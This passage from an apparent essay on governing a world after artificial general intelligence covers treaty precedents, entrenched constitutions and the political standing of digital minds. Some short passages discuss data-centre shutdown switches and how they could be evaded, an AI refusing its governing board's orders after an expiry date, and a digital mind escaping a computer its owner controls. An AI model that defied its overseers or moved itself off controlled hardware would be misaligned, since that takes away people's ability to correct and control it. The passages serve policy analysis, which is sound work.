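The United States would then pause its most advanced AI development for one month and hold a convention. Other countries that verifiably paused could send delegates. The delegates would draft treaties on the limits of AI development, new weapons, resources in space, the rights of digital beings, and how to protect democracy once machines could replace soldiers and police. MacAskill wants the threshold to come late enough for politicians to see the danger and for AI to help them think, but early enough that no country can yet ignore the others' threats.

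A month is very little time to settle all this. At Bretton Woods in 1944, delegates from 44 countries agreed in three weeks to create the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, but British and American officials had been preparing for more than two years. MacAskill expects governments would likewise do most of the drafting beforehand, which would help least with problems nobody had foreseen.

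He accepts that the plan depends on timing. If AI advanced too quickly, the convention would meet after one side had won, and the United States can pause without losing its lead only if it is more than a month ahead. The panel might also declare an intelligence explosion that never came, and governments would be slower to attend a second time. Some countries might sign generous promises because they didn't believe the threshold would ever arrive, and then refuse to keep them when it did.

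The convention has an important advantage over an interim arrangement because delegates would bargain while other countries could still put pressure on the United States. Under MacAskill's draft treaty, governments would make permanent arrangements within five years of developing AGI or in 2045, whichever came sooner. The permanent bargain could therefore come as late as five years after AGI, when outside pressure might no longer work.

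### Intelsat: a majority given up

MacAskill's model for a temporary arrangement is Intelsat, the organization that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States founded it in 1964 with western European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. The United States had about 60% of the votes, and a cap on new members' shares ensured it would keep a majority, but the most important decisions also needed some allied votes. COMSAT, an American company, managed the system.

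The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (HMSO, 1966) required a committee of the members to report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969. The US government had to call a conference within three months of the report. The members aimed to have new rules in force by 1970.

The committee reported in December 1968, and the conference opened the following February. The delegates took until May 1971 to agree on a text, which came into force in February 1973, three years after the target. Under the negotiated agreement, the United States gave up its majority and was limited to 40% of the votes, however much it used the system. COMSAT lost its management role after a transition that lasted until 1979, and members gained a procedure for setting up regional systems.

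But the interim agreement had no expiry date. It was to stay in force until the new arrangements replaced it, so the United States would have kept its majority if the talks had failed.

The United States had reasons to let them succeed. In 1964 everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so American negotiators traded later influence for speed and control over the early choices. They cared most about the type of satellite. AT&T, the American telephone company, planned satellites in lower orbits that would mainly serve rich countries. The government wanted satellites that stayed above one point on the Earth, because they worked with cheaper ground stations and could reach poorer countries that it hoped to win over from the Soviet Union.

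Other countries also had some leverage, because a global system needed ground stations on their territory and any member could leave on three months' notice. Forethought's study of Intelsat warns that the United States might be less willing to make the same trade if its dominance in AI grew.

### The review the United Nations never held

At the founding of the United Nations in 1945, many smaller states objected to the veto that the Charter gave the five permanent members of the Security Council. As a concession, they got a chance to reconsider the Charter ten years later. Under Article 109, if no review conference had met by then, a proposal to hold one would automatically go on the General Assembly's agenda in 1955. A simple majority of the Assembly and any seven of the Council's eleven members could then call the conference. In other years, the Assembly needed a two-thirds majority.

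The US State Department's *Position Paper Prepared in the Bureau of International Organization Affairs*, a confidential document written before the 1955 session, explains why so little came of this. The United States wanted a decision to hold a conference without setting a date, and it certainly did not want the conference in 1956, when it had an election. The Soviet bloc opposed the idea, Britain and France were reluctant, and no large group of states demanded a conference.

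Many governments blamed the organization's weaknesses on its members' policies rather than on the Charter, and some feared that a conference would make the Cold War worse. They also knew that any amendment would need ratification by all five permanent members, so any one of the five could preserve the veto even if its opponents won every vote at a conference.

The Assembly decided that a conference should take place at an "appropriate time" and set up a committee to propose one. The United Nations record of the debate includes an amendment that opened the committee to every member instead of a limited group. The committee met for two days in September 1967 and, according to its report, considered a draft resolution to keep it in existence in case a member asked it to meet again.

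Colombia put Charter review back on the Assembly's agenda in 1969, according to the United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal)*, but no review conference has ever met. Preparations for one produced a reference work on how the organization had applied each article of the Charter, and the United Nations still considers that work an essential tool.

### Why one renegotiation happened and the other did not

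| | Intelsat | UN Charter |
|---|---|---|
| Duty at the deadline | The United States had to call a conference | The Assembly had to consider whether to call one |
| Result if nobody agreed on new terms | The interim agreement continued | The Charter continued |
| What the strongest members expected | Their lead would shrink | They would keep the veto |
| Pressure from other members | They could leave or refuse ground stations | They could leave, but the veto would remain |

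The duty to hold a conference probably helped Intelsat, because the United States would have had to break a treaty to avoid one. But a conference on the Charter would still have faced the veto. The permanent members could accept reforms that left the veto alone, and by 1965 all five had ratified one such amendment, which enlarged the Security Council from eleven members to fifteen.

The main difference seems to be that Intelsat's strongest member expected to need the others more over time. Two cases can't prove this, and communications satellites mattered much less than control of the world would. But if this explanation is right, an AGI project would be more like the United Nations than Intelsat, because its lead might grow and its allies would lose their leverage once it no longer needed their chips or researchers.

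### What could make a ruler leave on time

Powerful states sometimes honour an end date. Under a 1977 treaty, the United States handed the Panama Canal to Panama at the end of 1999, although Panama by then had no army. The canal had become less important to the US Navy, and keeping it would have angered much of Latin America. A board that ruled the world would be giving up far more and would have no strong foreign governments to worry about.

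A reauthorization clause is useless if the ruler controls the people who vote on renewal. Germany's Enabling Act of 1933, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament, was due to expire after four years. By 1937 Hitler's party was the only legal one. Parliament renewed the act that year and again in 1939, and Hitler extended it himself in 1943.

MacAskill's draft treaty includes technical measures to prevent a seizure. Half the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all the founding members could use switches to shut down the data centres. The project would also encrypt the AI and divide it among the founders, so that nobody could use it unless two-thirds of them agreed. These measures would weaken once the AI was running, because whoever controlled the building it ran in might copy it, and a superintelligence could help them build data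 centres without switches.

The founders could also change what happens if talks fail. A country with 52% of the votes would have little reason to accept less if the old terms continued, but if its share automatically fell to 30%, it would gain by agreeing to 40%. The ban on war could stay in force while the rest of the board's powers lapsed, to avoid the gap that Madison feared. But somebody would still have to impose these terms on the strongest power in the world.

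Perhaps the AI could enforce the expiry date by refusing the old board's orders after the final day. A date is much easier to interpret than a word like "harm", and if the founders had solved alignment, the AI would not try to keep the board in office. But under MacAskill's draft, a two-thirds vote can amend the treaty, so the board could postpone the date before it arrived. To prevent that, the founders would have to forbid any change to the expiry rule, even if people later found good reasons for a longer term.

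## Constitutions that forbid their own abolition

Some countries have constitutional rules that no later vote may change. Germany adopted such rules in 1949 and Honduras in 1982. No liberal singleton exists, but these constitutions are the closest thing to one in practice, because each state is meant to uphold its permanent rules within its territory, even against majorities.

The philosopher Karl Popper gave a reason for such rules in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). If a society tolerates even people who are ready to destroy tolerance, they may succeed, a problem he called the paradox of tolerance. He thought it unwise to suppress intolerant doctrines while argument and public opinion could keep them in check, but he claimed a right to suppress people who answered arguments with fists or pistols. The German lawyer Karl Loewenstein, writing in American exile in 1937, had already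 proposed what he called militant democracy. Fascists were using free speech and elections to take power, so he urged democracies to ban private militias, political uniforms and, if necessary, whole parties. Both proposals require someone to judge which groups are dangerous enough to suppress.

### Germany's eternity clause

The German parliament can amend most of the constitution, the *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany*, by a two-thirds majority in both chambers. But Article 79(3), which Germans call the eternity clause, forbids any amendment that affects the division of the country into states, the states' part in making laws, or the principles of Articles 1 and 20. Article 1 makes human dignity inviolable, and Article 20 makes Germany a democratic and social federal state in which all public authority comes from the people and the government must obey the law. *Norway's Enduring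 Constitution* (Ginsburg and Melton, 2014) describes a forerunner of the clause in Norway's constitution of 1814, which forbids amendments that contradict its principles or alter its "spirit".

The eternity clause stops parliament from amending democracy away, but it may not bind a new constitution. Under Article 146, the Basic Law expires on the day that a new constitution, freely adopted by the German people, takes effect. Lawyers disagree about whether that constitution could drop the protected principles.

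### Banning parties

A party could also destroy democracy without amending the constitution, by winning power and ignoring it. Article 21 therefore lets the Federal Constitutional Court ban parties that seek to undermine or abolish the free democratic basic order. Only the federal government or one of the two chambers of parliament may request a ban on a nationwide party, and six of the eight judges must agree.

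In 1952 the court banned the Socialist Reich Party, which former Nazis had founded and which had won 11% of the vote in Lower Saxony the year before. In 1956 it banned the Communist Party, which had won only 2.2% in the previous federal election. The judges held that a party could be unconstitutional even if it had no prospect of success in the foreseeable future. Between 1951 and 1968, prosecutors investigated more than 100,000 people for communist activities, and courts convicted several thousand. In 1968 communists founded a new party with a similar name, and the government tolerated it, although the 1956 ban remained in force.

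In 2017 the court changed its test. It found that the National Democratic Party wanted to replace democracy with an authoritarian state based on ethnic descent, but refused to ban the party because there was no solid evidence that it could succeed. The party had fewer than 6,000 members and no seats in any state parliament. The Communist Party, which the court banned in 1956, might well have survived under this test.

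The new test protects harmless extremists but makes a ban hard to time. The court cannot ban a party while it is weak, and by the time the party is strong, a ban takes away the choice of millions of voters. The people who must request the ban may also fear losing the case or the next election.

Germany faces this problem with the Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party that won 20.8% of the vote in the 2025 federal election. In May 2025 the domestic intelligence agency classified the whole party as extremist. A Cologne court suspended the classification in February 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *Verwaltungsgericht Köln* (2026). The court found it sufficiently certain that some in the AfD were working against the democratic order, but not that they determined the character of the whole party. It plans to hear the full case from March 2027.

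In June 2026 the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil rights group, published a legal opinion that found the AfD unconstitutional. The opinion found that no faction in the party still publicly and consistently opposed its radicals, as news.at's *Gutachten* reports. After the AfD won the state election in Saxony-Anhalt on 6 September, several state premiers and federal ministers called for a ban or an examination of one, according to the blogger Nichau's *unerwartet* (2026). Deutschlandfunk's *AfD-Verbot* (2026) reports that Chancellor Friedrich Merz remained sceptical because of the legal hurdles. By early November, campaigners had collected more than a million signatures for an examination (Deutschlandfunk, *Mehr als eine Million Unterschriften für Prüfung von AfD-Verbot*, 2026), but nobody had yet applied to the court. In a May poll cited in Correctiv's *Debatte um AfD-Verbot*, 47%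 opposed a ban and 38% supported one.

German law leaves people largely free to take the first two steps of correction, which are noticing a mistake and saying so. Anyone may publish a book arguing that democracy is a mistake. Article 21 applies at the third step, when people organize to act on that belief, and Article 79(3) blocks the fourth, which is amending the protected principles. If those principles are right, this arrangement stops a takeover without banning arguments for one. If one of them is wrong, Germans could discover and discuss the error, but they might need a new constitution to correct it.

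### The Honduran president who could serve only once

Honduras's 1982 constitution prohibited even attempts to change its presidential term limit. The dictator Tiburcio Carías, who ruled from 1933 to 1949, had prolonged his rule by changing the constitution, and the drafters wanted to prevent a repetition. Article 239 limited presidents to one four-year term in their lives, and Article 374 forbade anyone to amend that limit (Landau 2015, *Honduras*). Article 239 also removed from office any official who tried to change the limit, and barred that person from office for ten years. The criminal code added five to ten years in prison for promoting re-election (Landau, Dixon and Roznai 2019, *From an unconstitutional constitutional amendment to an unconstitutional constitution*).

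In 2009 President Manuel Zelaya planned a non-binding vote on whether to call an assembly to write a new constitution. His opponents said he wanted to abolish the term limit, which he never admitted. Courts ruled the vote illegal, but he continued with it. On 28 June soldiers went to his home and put him on a plane to Costa Rica. Congress then declared that he had lost his office by violating Article 239, and made its own president head of state. Landau, who advised the country's truth commission, concludes that both sides broke the constitution, Zelaya by defying the courts and Congress by removing a president when it had no power to do so.

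The ban on proposals was meant to stop a president from seizing power, but it made the quarrel harder to settle. If Zelaya did want a second term, he couldn't say so and let others answer him. His opponents had to infer his aim, and the ban let them use that inference as a pretext for a coup.

The term limit lasted only six more years. In 2012 Congress illegally replaced four of the five judges in the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber after those four had struck down a law on the police. In April 2015 the new chamber set aside the term limit and the penalties that protected it. A former president and fifteen legislators from the governing party had brought the case. The judges argued that the rules violated free speech and the voters' free choice, and were no longer needed. President Juan Orlando Hernández, from the same party, won a second term in 2017 after a disputed count.

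The judges had a point about free speech, and Landau agrees that the penalty for proposing a change was badly drafted. But they could have struck down the penalty and kept the term limit. Instead, a few judges took the fourth step for a country that had been unable to take the second and third freely. They abolished the limit without asking the voters, even though an official who proposed a referendum on re-election risked his job. Hondurans could still vote out the party that had gained from the ruling, and in 2021 they did, electing Zelaya's wife, Xiomara Castro.

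Honduras is an extreme case, but ConstitutionNet's *Term Limits Manipulation across Latin America* finds that term limits failed, or were failing, in four of the five countries it examines. The exception was Colombia, where the constitutional court stopped a 2010 referendum that would have let President Álvaro Uribe run for a third consecutive term. Dixon and Landau, in *Constitutional End Games*, argue that a weaker ban often works better than a permanent one. A president who may run again after a break has less to gain by destroying the rule.

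### How long constitutions last

Two countries could be unrepresentative. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) identified 792 constitutions that independent states had adopted since 1789. By 2006, states had replaced 518 of them and suspended another 82, leaving 192 in force. The paper estimated that half of all constitutions end within 18 years and only 19% last 50. The average lifespan was 32 years in western Europe and about 12 in Latin America. The same team's book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), put the average predicted lifespan at 19 years, the same term Jefferson had proposed for every law.

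The researchers found that constitutions last longer when they are easy to amend. They used each constitution's amendment procedures to estimate how likely an amendment was in any given year. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13% for one that was one standard deviation harder to amend. If the risk of ending were the same every year, it would be about 0.7% a year for the flexible constitution and 4% for the rigid one. The book also stresses inclusion (wide public participation) and specificity (detailed rules on many subjects).

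New Hampshire fits this pattern. Its 1776 constitution had no amendment procedure and lasted eight years. Its 1784 constitution required a convention to reconsider it after seven years, and it is still in force. Friedman (2014) gives this example in *The Endurance of State Constitutions* but calls his evidence purely anecdotal. He also repeats the book's warning that a constitution that is too easy to change no longer limits ordinary politics.

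Norway shows how amendment can correct a value error. Its 1814 constitution barred Jews from the country. The poet Henrik Wergeland began campaigning against the ban in 1839, and parliament voted on repeal three times in the 1840s without reaching the necessary two-thirds. It lifted the ban in 1851, six years after Wergeland's death. Jews could hardly campaign in a country they were not allowed to enter, so the correction depended on someone who was free to speak for them. Under a clause like the Honduran one, any legislator who proposed lifting the ban would have lost his seat. Norwegians have since made hundreds of other amendments, including one that gave all women the vote in 1913.

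But flexibility also helps constitutions survive for a less admirable reason. In the researchers' theory, the greatest threat to a constitution is a president or prime minister who wants more power than it allows. If amendment is easy, such a leader can change the rules lawfully instead of discarding the constitution. This is how presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia removed limits on running again while their constitutions survived. A constitution can therefore last a long time without keeping its protections, so a liberal singleton cannot judge its rules by survival alone.

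In 2015 Ginsburg and Melton reported that amendment rules did not predict how often countries amended their constitutions. Habit, measured by how often a country had amended its previous constitution, seemed to matter more. Tsebelis (2021), in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*, disagrees. He criticizes the book for mixing legal rules with actual amendment rates in its measure of flexibility. He also argues that the written procedure may be irrelevant in dictatorships, so he studied only democracies, 94 in all. He gave important amendments more weight than trivial ones, and found that strict procedures lead to fewer significant amendments, while easy procedures allow them but don't guarantee them.

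Both studies count amendments rather than years of survival, so neither directly tests the figures of 70% and 13%. If habit matters more than the 2009 book assumed, founders who copied Norway's procedure might not get Norway's results. Tsebelis's finding gives founders more reason to care about the procedure, because people who want to correct a mistake still need a rule that lets them.

### Entrenchment gives power to interpreters

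Entrenchment makes a rule impossible to change lawfully, or much harder to change than other rules. People can still disagree about what the rule means. In 1857 the US Supreme Court held in *Dred Scott v. Sandford* that Black Americans could not be citizens. After the Civil War, the Fourteenth Amendment overturned that ruling. If the Constitution had forbidden amendments on citizenship, Americans could have corrected the ruling lawfully only by persuading the judges or waiting for new ones.

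The eternity clause gives German judges this kind of power. An amendment needs at least 420 of the 630 members of the lower house and 46 of the 69 votes in the upper house, yet five of the eight judges on a panel can declare it void. In 1970 the court considered an amendment that let the government tap telephones without telling the people concerned or allowing them to go to court. Five judges read the eternity clause narrowly and upheld the amendment. The other three read the same clause and thought the amendment violated the protected principles.

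How judges interpret a constitution also determines which moral mistakes ordinary politics can correct. In 1957 the court upheld the law against sex between men, in the harsher version the Nazis had introduced, although the constitution already called human dignity inviolable. Parliament was able to largely repeal the law in 1969 because the judges had held only that the constitution allowed it, not that the constitution required it.

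In 1975 the court went further and struck down an act of parliament that legalized abortion in the first twelve weeks of pregnancy. It held that the right to life and human dignity obliged the state to protect the fetus. The court partly relaxed its position in 1993. Whichever side is right about abortion, the judges' reading of a few very general words limited what voters could do. Founders who entrench a moral principle also give its interpreters the power to decide whom it covers.

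Anyone who wants to change a permanent rule therefore has a reason to capture the court. The Honduran Congress replaced the judges for other reasons, but the new judges abolished the term limit. Landau and colleagues point out that the chamber claimed it could "disapply" one part of the constitution to keep the whole coherent. Courts elsewhere had used a similar idea to stop amendments that threatened democracy, but the Honduran judges used it against the constitution's original text.

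Germany has better defences against capture. Its constitutional judges serve a single term of twelve years, and each normally needs two-thirds of the votes in one chamber of parliament to be elected. In December 2024 parliament wrote many of the court's rules into the Basic Law to protect them from a hostile majority, but it left the two-thirds requirement in an ordinary law, which a simple majority can change. Anyone who controlled parliament for long enough could therefore choose the judges who interpret the eternity clause.

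Founders could make the method of choosing judges permanent too. That would protect the court from a hostile majority, but a captured or mistaken court would then be just as hard to reform. This is a practical form of the lock-in paradox, because each rule added to protect an earlier one is another that later generations can't fix.

### What a world order would lack

Both countries had outside checks as well as their own constitutions. Foreign armies defeated the Nazi government, and the Western Allies oversaw the writing of the Basic Law. After the coup in Honduras, the Organization of American States suspended the country for two years and it lost much of its foreign aid, although this did not return Zelaya to power. Elkins and colleagues found that countries are more likely to replace their constitutions when their neighbours adopt new ones. A singleton would have no neighbours or foreign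 powers to influence it in these ways.

Courts can also correct their mistakes as judges are replaced. None of the judges who banned the Communist Party in 1956 were on the court in 2017, when it adopted a different test. New judges may be worse, as in Honduras, but they at least read the constitution afresh. An AI that ruled on hard cases by consulting stored copies of its founders would not have this turnover.

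Finally, people can revolt. Since 1968 the Basic Law has given Germans a right to resist anyone who tries to abolish the constitutional order, if no other remedy is available. As Elkins and colleagues point out, a constitution has no outside guarantor. It restrains a ruler when enough citizens, officials or soldiers refuse to accept a violation, and a written text helps them agree on what counts as a violation. An enforcer with a robot army would not need their cooperation.

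If even the more flexible constitutions kept ending at the rate that leaves 70% in force after fifty years, fewer than one in a thousand would last a millennium. Most people who live under a mistaken constitution can therefore expect war, revolution or reform to end it eventually, whatever its text forbids. A successful singleton would prevent the wars and revolutions, so its inhabitants would depend much more on the reforms its founders had allowed.

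## When the inhabitants are AI systems

The inhabitants of a liberal singleton might be mostly digital, either uploads or AI systems with views and interests of their own. Someone could edit their opinions, run a million copies of their opponents or keep them on a machine that someone else owned. Henrik Wergeland could campaign for Norway's Jews because nobody could do any of this in his case. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) think it is not obvious whether present or near-future AI is conscious to any degree. They expect that some AI systems could be, and they tentatively suggest how a society might protect such minds. Whether or not they were conscious, digital inhabitants could help a singleton notice errors in its values only if they were able to disagree with it.

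### A million copies with one opinion

*Bridging Dependence* (2026) sets out the jury theorem, a reason to trust majorities that the French mathematician Condorcet gave in 1785. If voters choose independently between two answers, and each voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows. When each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time in a group of three and about 98% of the time in a group of 101.

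Copies don't vote independently. If a million identical minds consider the same evidence in the same way, they are all right or all wrong, and their majority is right only 60% of the time. Real copies would differ a little, through chance or separate experience. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures how much information such a group contains with a standard formula:

effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

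Here n is the number of voters and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. With a correlation of 0.5, ten voters provide as much evidence as 1.8 independent voters, and a million provide only as much as 2. A billion inhabitants could therefore approve a rule and provide only about as much evidence for it as two independent voters would.

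The same problem could affect a government. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill imagines Stalin filling every post in the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of his own mind. These officials would all miss the same things Stalin missed.

### Do today's models make the same mistakes?

An order could try to avoid this by using many different models, but they might still make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. With 71 models and 14,042 questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. With 349 models and 12,032 questions, most of which offered ten choices, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the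 same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed.

Recent models show a similar pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers to a request was better. On 400 pairs, each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. The errors of five small models that anyone can download had a correlation of 0.20, but those models were right only 66% of the time on average.

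People also tend to make the same mistakes as each other, though perhaps less than AI models do. Kohli asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of short texts fit together, for example whether one sentence follows from another. Together, the nine were worth between 2.2 and 2.5 independent votes, compared with 4.0 to 5.8 for people on the same tasks. But the answer key was the majority opinion of 100 people, so a mistake that most people share would have counted as the right answer. Forecasts avoid this problem because they are checked against what happens. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older models on 568 forecasting questions. It cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people.

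A test on legal questions suggests that a majority of AI systems could overrule dissenters who are right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, though sometimes perhaps by luck. A majority vote was correct on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The majority therefore outvoted a correct minority on about one question in seven.

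Questions without a correct answer are closer to moral debate. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied more than 70 models and reported in detail on 25. They gave each model 100 open-ended requests, such as to write a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Most of the metaphors compared time to a river.

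Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reply that such similarity scores exaggerate the sameness. Answers to one request score about 0.7 even when they express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, because they share a topic and a style. Answers in the original data still exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as answers with different ideas did, so some sameness remains. But people have also compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and neither team has a matching set of human answers to show whether people's answers vary more.

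### Why the results may not hold for later systems

Shared errors can also come from the answer key. Suppose 4% of the answers in a key are wrong, and three judges each make real mistakes on another 4% of the questions, independently of one another. All three judges appear wrong whenever the key is wrong, so their apparent errors have a correlation of about 0.48, close to the 0.56 that Hossain and his co-authors measured. Nobody has shown that faulty keys explain their result, but a few bad answers in the key matter more when the models are more accurate.

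Groups of models can also do better than their members. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, found that programs trained to combine several models' forecasts beat every individual model. He cautions that some models had been trained on data from after the events they were forecasting, which distorted comparisons between models.

Later systems might differ from one another more than today's do. Most current models learned from much of the same text, and in these tests they answered without debating first. Digital inhabitants could have different training, different work and decades of separate memories. They could also become more alike, if accurate models keep sharing errors or if developers train each new model on the output of older ones. The experiments are therefore a good reason for an order to check whether its inhabitants think independently, but they aren't enough to predict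 the result.

### How to count the copies

Suppose an order is debating a rule that would let a computer's owner delete a mind that cannot pay for its upkeep. A million copies of one bookkeeping model support the rule because bookkeeping pays well, and none of them considers that a newer model might soon do their work for less. A thousand minds with different training and histories oppose the rule.

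The table shows three ways to count them. The last row assumes an error correlation of 0.9 among the copies, 0.2 among the varied minds, and zero between the two groups.

| Method | Votes for the copies | Votes for the varied minds | Copies' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per mind | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 99.9% |
| One vote per model | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Votes reduced for shared errors | 1.1 | 5 | 18% |

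If every mind has a vote, whoever can make the most copies wins elections. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of minds. Giving each country a fixed share of the votes would stop countries from gaining influence by making copies, but parties within a country could still do so.

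Giving each model one vote, however many copies of it exist, removes the incentive to make copies for their votes. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) similarly suggests that people who duplicate themselves might have to share their voting power with the duplicates. But a million copies of a model working as bookkeepers, each of whom could one day be killed under the rule, would have a single vote between them. After ten years of separate work, they might also differ as much as sisters do, and somebody would have to decide when a copy becomes a different person. An owner could exploit that decision by making a trivial change to each copy and registering a million new models.

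Reducing voters' weight for shared errors seems fairer, but it requires knowing when they are wrong. Hossain and his co-authors estimate shared errors from a small set of questions with trusted answers, and nobody has a trusted answer to whether owners may delete minds. If the order measured agreement instead, it would penalize voters who agree because they are right, as the opponents of slavery did.

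The difficulty arises partly because a vote both gives evidence about which answer is right and protects the voter's interests. A million copies of an AI add little evidence, but each has a life to lose. The order could publish their argument once and let everyone judge it on its merits, so that repeating it would gain nothing. It could also forbid deleting any mind without its consent, whatever the majority decided. Counting votes would then be less dangerous, though other questions would still have to be decided that way.

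Some minds might be impossible to count. The online post *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* objects that Bostrom and Shulman's list is too conservative and treats AI too much like people. It compares the list to adapting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights after its basic concepts have stopped making sense. "One person" might be such a concept if minds could merge, split and share memories.

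### Editing the disagreement away

MacAskill points out in an essay for Forethought that the beliefs and preferences of digital people would be stored in their code or in the numbers that make up their neural networks. Someone who understood AI well enough could change them precisely. Suppose a digital lawyer argues that deleting poor minds is murder, and one night her owner edits her to care less about them. The next morning she sincerely defends the deletions. She still has her right to free speech, and her friends may think she lost the argument fairly.

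A censored person still disagrees and may speak later, but editing a digital mind removes the doubt itself, so correction stops before anyone has spoken. An attacker could edit a whole population this way, and Bostrom and Shulman warn that a breach of computer security could lead to mass murder or mass alteration. An attacker also has more reason to target digital minds than humans, because massacring humans destroys the economy they ran, whereas an attacker who alters or replaces digital minds can keep the computers working for him.

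People might also edit themselves. MacAskill imagines a religious zealot who makes his faith immune to evidence, and a political extremist who proves her loyalty by making it permanent. Communities might press their members to adopt an unshakeable horror of views the community condemns. This would be hard to forbid in a liberal order, which normally lets adults decide what to do with their own minds. But someone who makes herself permanently want to obey a teacher is also deciding for all her later selves.

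Requiring consent to every edit would help, but an owner could first edit a mind to make it consent. A stronger safeguard would be to store an unedited copy with an independent body, which could wake the copy and ask whether it accepts the change. This check could still confuse tampering with learning, as with the stored copies of Mill. An independent record of every edit would help tell the two apart.

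Routine replacement might remove AI critics even if their owners never edit them. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to favour frequently erasing obsolete minds and running the newest edition on the same hardware. A mind that needed years to recognize an injustice might be erased first, and its replacement would not remember what its predecessor had seen.

### Leaving a computer that someone else owns

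A software mind could travel at almost no cost. If it took up one terabyte, a connection of ten gigabits a second would transfer it in under fourteen minutes, and its friends could move the same way. Bostrom and Shulman think a mind could survive such a move, and that moving it need not be wrong if it consents.

The owner of the computer an AI runs on can disconnect the computer from the network or pause the AI, and a paused AI cannot ask for help or know that it is waiting. Even an AI that can ask for help may face a long wait. If it ran a thousand times faster than a human brain, waiting a day for an official to answer would feel like nearly three years.

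A successful escape might not end the captivity either. Moving software usually means copying it, so the owner could keep using the original. An exit right for digital minds would therefore have to let every copy left behind choose whether to leave. The owner might reply that the mind's skills are his intellectual property. Bostrom and Shulman note that pirating a digital mind could amount to kidnapping, but also that a group of copies may depend on its intellectual property to earn a living.

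The mind also needs a community that will admit it. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which twenty employers each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of the applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with an expected 0.3% if each employer had ranked them at random. Some of them may have been unsuitable for the job. But if communities screened newcomers with similar models, one shared mistake could lead all of them to reject the same mind.

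Bostrom and Shulman argue that society must be able to govern any hardware that could house digital minds, including private computers, to protect those minds from hidden abuse. They suggest a digital inspector that could search a computer, report whether it had found a crime and then forget everything else, so that the search wouldn't expose unrelated private information. The inspector's code could be public so that everyone could check how it worked.

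However, Bostrom and Shulman also point out that a powerful AI could create conscious beings inside its own mind and torture them, so enforcing the law might require monitoring private thought. An inspector that can recognize torture in a mind could perhaps recognize disloyalty too. Much would depend on who wrote the list of crimes it looked for, and whether the inhabitants could read that list.

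### Minds that never wish to leave

Designers can also prevent dissent. MacAskill expects that after artificial general intelligence arrives, most new beings will probably be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences. People may eventually be able to choose their biological children's preferences too. A dictator could then fill the world with subjects who sincerely supported him. He wouldn't need to spy on them, because he would know they would never rebel.

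A world whose AI inhabitants were designed to favour its ruler could look liberal. They could publish anything, vote in honest elections and move wherever they liked, and they would still keep choosing the same ruler. Nozick's thought experiment rules this out by forbidding creators to give people a built-in preference for the creator's world. In practice, someone would have to enforce that rule against everyone who builds AI systems, including the enforcer's own makers.

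Values could become fixed even without a dictator. MacAskill cites the physicist Max Planck's view that science advances when older scientists die and a new generation takes over. If moral progress works the same way, it needs newcomers who have not absorbed all their elders' convictions. Well-meaning parents and companies might each give new minds the accepted morality of the day, and together they could preserve its errors permanently. If designers in 1800 could have done this, many would have made minds that respected the property rights of slaveholders.

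Shulman and Bostrom consider designing digital minds in ways that would protect humans, whom those minds might greatly outnumber. One possibility they discuss is a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold humans' rights and to pass on the same attitude to the minds they design. This might prevent a terrible injustice, but if the arrangement was based on mistaken values, most voters would have a built-in reason to keep it. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether engineering such consent is itself objectionable, and compare it to choosing children's dispositions by altering their genes.

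In their later paper, Bostrom and Shulman hold that giving an AI particular motives is not wrong in general. They want a mind to be likely to approve of its own creation, but they think its approval would not excuse making it miserable. They also think AI systems capable of informed consent should work only if they give it. But they warn that consent is not always enough, because one unusually compliant mind could copy itself into an enormous exploited class.

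These protections deal mainly with welfare, but a contented mind could still be unable to question a rule. An order that wanted dissenters could forbid designers from making minds loyal to its protected rules, while allowing them to make minds averse to violence. Designers would still have to give each mind some values, because a mind that cared about nothing would have no reason to object to anything.

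### Better debaters or the same debate repeated

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that digital minds could have intellectual virtues beyond the human range. Such a mind might start with extensive moral knowledge and always want to do what is right. They raise this while discussing how good a digital life could be, but these virtues would also improve public debate. Digital citizens might care less about status and admit mistakes more readily. Copies of one mind could each investigate a different side of a question and then compare findings. Minds that ran much faster than human brains could shorten a long reflection.

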